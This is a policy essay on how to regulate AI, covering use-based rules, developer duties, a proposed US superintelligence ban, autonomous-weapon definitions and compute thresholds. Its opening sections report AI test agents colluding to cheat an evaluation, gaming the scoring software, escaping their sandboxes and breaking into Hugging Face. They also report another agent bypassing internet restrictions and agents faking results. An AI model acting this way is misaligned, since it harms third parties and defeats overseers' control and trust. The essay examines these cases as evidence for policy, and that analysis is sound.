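The main objection to use-based rules is that some harm happens before there is a product or a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 of them worked in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them. Between 7 and 13 July, they used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, according to Greenblatt (2026). They found a general method of cheating within four hours and spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the results. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging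 Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

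Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. In August it announced that it would pause some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These were the company's own decisions. It paused other work after an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

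None of the agencies in the three-jobs example would have been watching. OpenAI had not sold the agents to a hospital, a school or a bank, so no sector regulator could have asked about them beforehand.

The incident also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expect people to trust an AI system with consequential decisions only after it has worked reliably in less important settings. A system that followed its goal without common sense would, they argue, fail early, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did fail early, but they broke into another company's computers in the process. Trial and error protects the public only if the trials are contained, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment.

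### Defects that every product inherits

Regulating uses can also be an inefficient way to deal with a fault in the model itself. The UK government's 2024 response gives the hypothetical example of a biased model that underlies services in both healthcare and recruitment. The bias could lead to discrimination in both, and two regulators would have to discover it separately. If a thousand companies build products on the model, each may have to find the fault and work around it, whereas the developer might be able to fix it once.

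Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because an attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used model can exploit it in every product that depends on that model. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their remedy is more competition between models. But as long as many products share a model, the comparison suggests that its maker should be responsible for fixing it, as Microsoft was for fixing Windows.

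The law often puts responsibility on someone other than the company best able to fix the problem. In a hypothetical example from the UK government, a small accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The tool discriminates against a job applicant. Under equality law, the applicant can usually hold only the accountancy firm liable, although it probably knows least about the model and can do least to fix it.

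However, some behaviors are faults only in certain settings. A model that refuses to discuss doses of dangerous drugs may suit a school but not a hospital. The inherited-defect argument is strongest for faults that would be bad in almost any product, such as a security hole, and weaker for those that depend on the setting.

### How far existing law can reach

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that breaking into a company's computers is already illegal, whoever or whatever does it. But criminal law is much better suited to deliberate wrongdoing than to laboratory accidents. Computer-misuse offences generally require a person who knowingly gained access without permission. An engineer who set up a test and didn't expect the agents to leave it would not obviously meet this condition, and nobody can prosecute the agents.

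Civil liability fits better, because a company in Hugging Face's position could sue for negligence and a court could ask whether the developer took reasonable care to contain its agents. Each new incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the next one. METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Liability could also help with inherited defects, since a court may find a developer negligent if its carelessness caused foreseeable damage, and a large customer such as a hospital group can write a promise of repairs into its contract. But a small firm like Count Your Pennies has much less bargaining power, and some British laws don't apply to developers based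 abroad.

A lawsuit compensates victims only after the damage, and only as far as the company can pay. In a passage quoted by Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Ball himself accepts that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes. He thinks governments are best placed to handle such risks. Liability is therefore a reasonable answer to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a poor one to an accident that could cost more than the developer is worth.

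Victims and investigators also need to learn what happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that cases like this one do not go unreported. It also suggests that American state laws may be poorly suited to such cases. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. Use-based regulators would struggle to arrange that because the developer holds most of the evidence.

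A better reply is that testing is itself an activity that governments can regulate. Laboratories that study dangerous germs already have to follow containment rules, long before their research leads to a vaccine. A law could likewise require companies to isolate agents during hacking tests, monitor them, and report escapes. The forbidden act would be fairly clear, and an inspector could check the precautions without deciding whether the model is safe for every purpose. Such rules could add to rules on use rather than replace them. Lawfare notes that American aviation law works this way, since the FAA approves new aircraft before they fly and also regulates pilots, maintenance and landing.

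This reply largely answers the Hugging Face objection, but it gives up part of the original position. Most tests of AI are harmless, and it would be absurd to inspect a student who is checking whether a small model can do algebra. The law would have to single out the tests that need strict containment. The type of test is a partial guide, since a hacking test is riskier than an algebra test, but a weak model is unlikely to break out of either. Lawmakers would therefore also have to define the models covered by how capable they are or which company trained them, and use-based rules were supposed to make such definitions unnecessary.

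## The case for early government action on general-purpose AI

People who want governments to act early on general-purpose AI think some rules must apply to the technology itself or to the companies that develop it. They disagree about what to do first. Some want binding safety duties for frontier developers, others want a ban on superintelligence, and a more cautious group wants governments to hire experts and gather information before restricting anything.

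### An early answer to "too early"

Others agreed with Bostrom that it was too soon for governments to act. In 2015 Andrew McAfee, who co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*, wrote that it was "way too early for explicit AI policy". Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, told the BBC that it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, replied that governments already had AI policies, whether or not they called them that.

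A government that declined to think about AI would still govern it, but without a plan. American government agencies, for example, had paid for much of the basic research, and several states had rules for driverless cars. Patent law affected who could use an algorithm, and liability law affected where companies tried out their products. Even school curricula mattered, because pupils would look for work in an economy that AI had changed.

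Brundage and Bryson also thought governments knew enough to start acting. They suggested a federal commission on AI and robotics, because expertise was limited and scattered across agencies. For example, the Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating unintentionally. Brundage and Bryson wanted more public money for civilian research, including safety research, and a service to help charities, small firms and local governments use AI. They also wanted agencies to plan for several possible futures, including one in which AI competes with people across a wide range of mental work.

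This is a good answer to McAfee, who objected to explicit AI policy of any sort, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who already supported rules for drones and self-driving cars and public funding for safety research. Regulators could know how to regulate driverless cars without knowing what to require of a superintelligent system. But nothing on Brundage and Bryson's list requires that knowledge, so a government could have started on all of it in 2016.

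### Binding duties for developers

Seven years later Brundage, by then at OpenAI, helped write a much more demanding proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023). It covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gives three reasons why they need their own rules.

General-purpose AI is harder to regulate than narrow applications such as lethal autonomous weapons, partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer can forecast fairly well how much a larger model's average error will fall, but not which particular skills it will pick up. Users also keep finding new abilities after release, by writing better prompts or connecting the model to other software. Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is on the market, because people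 find wordings that get around its training to refuse certain requests. Finally, anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy, and no regulator can recall all the copies.

These are mostly reasons to act before release. A hospital regulator or a fraud investigator usually acts after it, when it may be impossible to remove the ability. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to be involved while the developer is still training and testing the model. They propose a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report their activities, and a way to enforce compliance. Enforcement could mean a regulator with the power to punish breaches or, more strictly, a licence that a company needs before it can release or even train a frontier model.

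They also propose initial standards under which developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the findings to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it for new dangers afterwards. A government that followed this advice would begin by making frontier developers register and report, and by appointing a body to write the standards, neither of which would force anyone to stop work.

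In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call for well-funded government institutions that can act quickly. They want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally dangerous systems. They would also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Regulators already use safety cases in fields such as aviation.

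Putting the burden of proof on developers is a clever way around Bostrom's objection, because a government doesn't need to know how to make a system safe if the developer has to persuade it that the system is safe. But the regulator still has to judge whether the developer's argument succeeds. If nobody knows how to show that a very capable system is safe, an honest regulator would have to turn down every application, and the requirement would act as a ban, though the legislature never voted for one.

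Some of the companies that would be subject to such rules now want more oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump's resistance to more oversight has put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

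Companies will find it harder to coordinate the pace of AI development without government help. If most of them agree to slow down, any company that refuses gains an advantage, and the agreement may also break antitrust law. They would probably need a government to permit the agreement or to impose the same limit on everyone. Because a limit could also protect the companies already in the lead, there is good reason not to let those companies write it.

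### Banning superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think safety duties of this kind are far too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt, so governments should stop everyone from building one. Their ban would start with countries gathering the most advanced AI chips where international inspectors could monitor them. Keeping more than eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else would be illegal. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous.

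The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a much shorter statement in October 2025. The statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted this passage in a draft bill on data centres.

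Supporters think a ban is the clear, concrete measure Bostrom was waiting for, because it doesn't depend on knowing what would make superintelligence safe. A health inspector can close a restaurant before anyone knows which dish made the customers ill, and a government can likewise tell companies not to build something nobody knows how to control. In their view, the less anyone understands about control, the stronger the case for stopping.

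Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it.

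Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a court could impose the "corporate death penalty" on a company and up to 20 years in prison on a person. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some people in the industry still support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz told the press that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

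The companies would have to stop some of their work on the day this law took effect. The department wouldn't exist yet, so the companies would have to rely on the wording of the statute to decide which work counted as advanced.

### What a ban has to define

That wording is difficult to get right, and the sponsors' own descriptions of superintelligence differ. In the summary of 3 September, it included any AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

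A chat model as good as a person at drafting, translation and algebra might count as superintelligence under the first description but not the second. Both leave open whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert. Under both, an AI also counts if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on his technology blog, points out that a system could meet this condition without being generally intelligent, for instance if it could only design pathogens. That suits the bill's purpose but makes it harder for a company's lawyers to tell engineers what they may train.

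The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Each could cover ordinary software. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving people. As Ganglani notes, engineers already automate the search for better training settings, which is a weak form of self-improvement. A statute would need to define how much deception or self-improvement is too much.

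*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. In the announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors described AI agents that had hacked into other companies' systems and AI that had helped people create new viruses. Ganglani, by contrast, thinks no current model comes close to the definition of superintelligence. They could both be right, because the list of precursors is much broader than the definition.

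Sanders and Casar may intend that breadth. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems, and Casar says the bill would immediately halt some of them, such as the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. Supporters of a ban can also accept a crude boundary more easily than supporters of ordinary rules. If banning too much delays some useful products and banning too little kills everyone, it makes sense to ban too much. But this argument depends on the claim that superintelligence would probably be fatal. People who put that risk at 1% rather than 95% will care much more about the benefits lost to a ban, especially if they agree with Bostrom that delay also causes deaths.

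The word "superintelligence" has become harder to use in American politics. At the United Nations in September, Trump announced that government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. A law can define the term, but voters may now think a ban on superintelligence means a ban on AI.

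Legislators must also decide whether a ban should end, and under what conditions. In Sanders and Casar's bill, the ban on superintelligence is permanent, so only Congress could lift it. The pause on advanced AI would end when the department had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The length of the pause would therefore depend on the administration in charge. An administration that wants faster progress could quickly issue weak rules, while one that dislikes AI could take years to issue any.

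The Future of Life Institute's conditions are closer to what most people would want to know before going ahead. But they are hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which scientists count and how large a majority makes a consensus. They also bring back the problem the ban was supposed to avoid, because a government that imposed the ban without knowing how to make superintelligence safe couldn't end it until scientists did know.

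Some critics accept the aim but object to one country acting alone. Casar told reporters that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had pushed back on a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against development abroad, but it would not delay the American pause until agreements were reached. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach".

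### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building their ability to regulate well later. They start from three assumptions: AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within 15 years; its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, particularly with sensible governance; and nobody knows how or when this transformation will arrive, or how best to govern it.

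If all this is true, Winter and Bullock argue, then detailed rules written today are likely to be wrong, but a government that doesn't prepare will regulate hastily and badly when it has to. They compare transformative AI to nuclear weapons. It would have been foolish to write detailed regulations for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them, but almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy them now. They also reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove that AI is harmless. They think this requirement would stop development for the foreseeable future, while research in authoritarian countries would almost certainly continue.

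The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation. Even if there is a 95% chance that the money for some measure is wasted, they say, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify it many times over. The calculation is simple. If a measure costs C and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit B, it is worth the money when

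0.05 × B > C,

or when the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. With stakes this high, nearly any realistic programme passes. The trouble is that the same reasoning would justify nearly unlimited spending on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, and a treasury can't say yes to everyone. It also works only for measures that do no harm when they fail, which is why Winter and Bullock are much more careful about anything that would slow innovation.

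Their programme starts with practical steps. The government would offer better pay and hire faster, and might set up a "reserve corps" of industry experts to call on in an emergency. It would require frontier developers to report on their models, publicly where the information is harmless and confidentially where it is sensitive. It would protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers, even when their company has broken no law. Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it could replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

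Testing models before release is another part of the plan. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. An institute like this can find a flaw while the developer still has several ways to fix it. It also gives a government some staff who have worked with the models, so it doesn't have to recruit them during a crisis. Winter and Bullock take no position on whether such tests should be mandatory.

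Winter and Bullock's plan overlaps a good deal with *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. Both include outside testing and reporting duties, and a duty to report is itself a binding rule. They differ mainly on the power to stop a company. Anderljung and colleagues want to create a way to enforce safety standards now, and they consider licences, while Winter and Bullock would wait until the need for such restrictions is clear.

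Some people worry that a regulator with more capacity will use it too eagerly. Winter and Bullock consider this objection and reply that elected politicians can supervise the regulator, and that the powers to gather information, protect whistleblowers and hire staff are hard to abuse. This is fair, but information and staff alone can't stop a dangerous release. A government that wants to act quickly also needs legal powers in reserve, and those are easier to overuse.

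### How a trigger works

An if-then commitment is one way to hold a power in reserve while limiting how a regulator can use it. The company or the government decides in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, a certain safeguard must follow. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get this help from it.

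Turning this into law would require specific numbers. Suppose a government institute recruits 100 volunteers with no training in biology and sets them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. Half of them may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the new model. Under the law, the developer must take further precautions before release if the success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher in the group with the model. If 10 of the 50 volunteers succeed with the internet alone (20%) and 22 of the 50 succeed with the model (44%), the difference is 24 points. The developer must then add safeguards and secure the weights against theft, and it may release the model only after a team of hired attackers has failed to get the forbidden help in, say, 200 hours. If only 15 of the 50 had succeeded with the model (30%), the developer could have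 released it without these precautions.

People who disagree about the future of AI can support the same rule if its safeguards take effect only when AI develops dangerous abilities. Someone who expects AI to stay fairly harmless will expect the safeguards never to be triggered, so they should impose no burden. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year gets a binding response to them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose triggers of this sort in *Science*, with requirements that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows down.

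So far companies have mostly made these promises to themselves. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as promising in 2025 to stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic as promising in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But a company can also rewrite its own promise. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause matters most under competitive pressure, which is a good argument for putting the trigger for a pause in a law that binds every frontier developer.

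Even a legal trigger may go off too late. Suppose the institute repeats its study every six months, and new software gives a released model the dangerous ability one month after the last study. The next study starts five months later and takes three months, and the safeguards take another three, so the public is exposed for 11 months. If the ability doubles every four months, it will have grown almost sevenfold by then (2 to the power of 11/4 is about 6.7).

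Winter and Bullock note that institutions are bad at recognising exponential growth. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. But they also warn against assuming that such trends will last, a mistake investors made with Japan's economy in the 1980s. Their own strategy could also respond too late, because it would postpone restrictions on developers until the need for regulation is clear, and Congress could easily take more than a year after that to pass a law.

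Lawmakers can set the trigger lower, perhaps at 10 points instead of 20 in the example, so that it goes off while the ability is still weak. This would cause more false alarms and delay some harmless models, which supporters of a ban would gladly accept but Winter and Bullock would not. More frequent tests also help. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold, so that faster progress would lead to more testing.

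Tests at fixed points would not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rule that developers must stop a test and tell the government if agents escape from the test environment would be easy to write. It would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they work, because OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

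## Can the regulated thing be defined and found?

The sponsors of the American bill to ban superintelligence struggled to define what it would cover. Diplomats have had similar trouble defining autonomous weapons for more than a decade, although a weapon is a physical object with a single purpose. Both groups also need a way to find the systems they define, because a precise definition is of little use if nobody can detect violations.

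### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), written for the U.S. armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no further action from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model are not.

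The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new one drops the word "human". This makes no practical difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters more, because most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can use them, while semi-autonomous weapons don't. The directive bans neither kind. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a nonexistent American rule requiring a human in the loop.

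The ICRC also looks at whether a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, but its definition covers mines, which the American directive leaves out.

China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) lists its five criteria. The weapon must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania notes that a weapon with an emergency shutdown would not qualify. Delegations at the April 2018 talks discussed a "stop button" as a possible defining feature, according to a United Nations record.

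China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same five criteria to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which a treaty might ban. "Acceptable" weapons can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. A ban on the unacceptable kind would change very little, because the law of armed conflict already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons and few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off.

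The differences are easier to see with three actual kinds of system:

| System | American definition | Red Cross definition | China's five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous | Almost certainly not covered |
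| Drone whose operator approves every suggested target | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |

The ship's gun detects an incoming missile by radar and fires within seconds, while the crew watches and can stop it. It meets both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions of an autonomous weapon, but neither is trying to ban it. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which include missiles. A broad definition therefore need not lead to a broad ban, as long as the rules that use it distinguish among the weapons and uses it covers.

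A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition, because its operator chooses a type of target rather than a particular radar. But it falls outside China's criteria, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn new functions as it flies. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 circle and dive in much the same way, but they are semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. The weapon could then pursue that target even after losing the radio link.

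The drone whose operator approves its attacks looks like the easiest case, at least if the approval is more than the button press by a 19-year-old that Bostrom describes. But it becomes the hardest case if the drone could also attack without approval.

### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. The American directive leaves some doubt about how to classify such a drone, because it defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do but semi-autonomous ones by what they are "intended" to do. The Altius may be able to attack alone even if no one intends it to.

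The CCW's expert group has tried to define lethal autonomous weapons, but in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. The group's draft at the time, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The word "identify" had been one of the most debated issues of an earlier session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. It could give governments a loophole, since a commander who tells a weapon to look for a certain type of tank has arguably done some of the identifying. The chair put "identify" back in, but under the draft a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

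The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the group understood its working definition to cover whatever a weapon "is capable of" doing. He also said the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. On that reading, the Altius would seem to count as autonomous even when an operator approves every attack. The test is more cautious than the American one, but it might cover many drones that armies use under close control.

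Even the agreed parts leave hard cases. The chair explained that a weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it attacks a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person chose or selecting targets themselves.

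General-purpose AI also makes it harder to define what belongs to a weapon system. The American directive covers weapon systems, but AI agents may soon gather intelligence, plan attacks and propose them to commanders before anyone fires a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The Pentagon will have to decide whether a chat model that helps plan a strike is part of a weapon.

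### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Like the expert group's wording, this definition depends on what a system can do. An autonomous weapon has to do only three things, which the expert group could list, but the Act does not say how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them.

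In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said it would normally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic a computer performs. The threshold is only an indication, and a model that only transcribes speech remains narrow even if its training took ten times that amount.

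Lawmakers have set higher thresholds for the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶ and counts the computation used to improve a model after its first training run.

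Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in all. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes roughly another 4N. The total is 6N for each token, which the developer repeats for D tokens.

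For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These are the sizes of two models in the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024. Both models are far above the EU's lower threshold. Only the larger one exceeds the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵, and neither reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the larger model would face the EU's extra duties but not California's. The smaller one would cross the EU's upper threshold if Meta trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, though nothing suggests that a model suddenly becomes dangerous at that point.

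Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should include only that fraction. A developer who counts them all will overstate the computation, perhaps by a factor of ten.

### Why computation is a poor measure of risk

More computation usually makes a model more capable, other things being equal, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would be just as capable but would fall below the EU's upper threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train models above the threshold, including some that were unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models that were trained efficiently while covering less capable ones that were not.

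In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can pick up much of the larger one's skill without repeating all the training. If it has 8 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²² operations, less than half the EU's lower threshold. The AI Act says that generating artificial training data also counts, so a developer could add the computation that the large model used to write the answers. But a regulator may find it hard to learn where the data came from, especially if the large model belongs to another company.

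The measured size of a training run can depend heavily on which steps the developer counts, as an older example shows. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and only 64 to train the network. A rule that counted only the second step would have missed about 99% of the chips. Developers of chat models now use similar practice to improve their models' reasoning, so the problem applies to those models too.

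Training thresholds also ignore the computation used to run a model. Many recent models give better answers if they work through a problem at length or try it many times. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a 10,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A thousand attempts would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the computation used in training, but they might let the model find a flaw in a bank's software that it would otherwise miss. The training figure would also be the same whether OpenAI ran one agent in its July hacking test or the 1,200 that worked together.

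Finally, a large amount of training does not in itself make a model dangerous. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to write fiction may be less useful to a poisoner than a much smaller one trained on biological data. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but lawmakers can make such exceptions only for dangers they have already thought of.

### Thresholds as a first filter

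Most of these criticisms are less serious if the threshold is used only to choose which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. The calculation takes little work, and the threshold spares universities and small companies that train small models from proving that those models are harmless. Tests of dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk, but they require some way to choose which models to test.

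The AI Act allows exceptions to its upper threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. The Commission can also change the number as the technology changes. This makes the law more accurate but less predictable, because a company below the threshold can't be sure that it will stay free of the extra duties.

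The threshold works less well when the most dangerous models are small. An efficient or distilled model may fall below it, and the Commission would then have to learn about the model from researchers, customers or an accident. Lowering the threshold would capture more of these models, but also many harmless ones.

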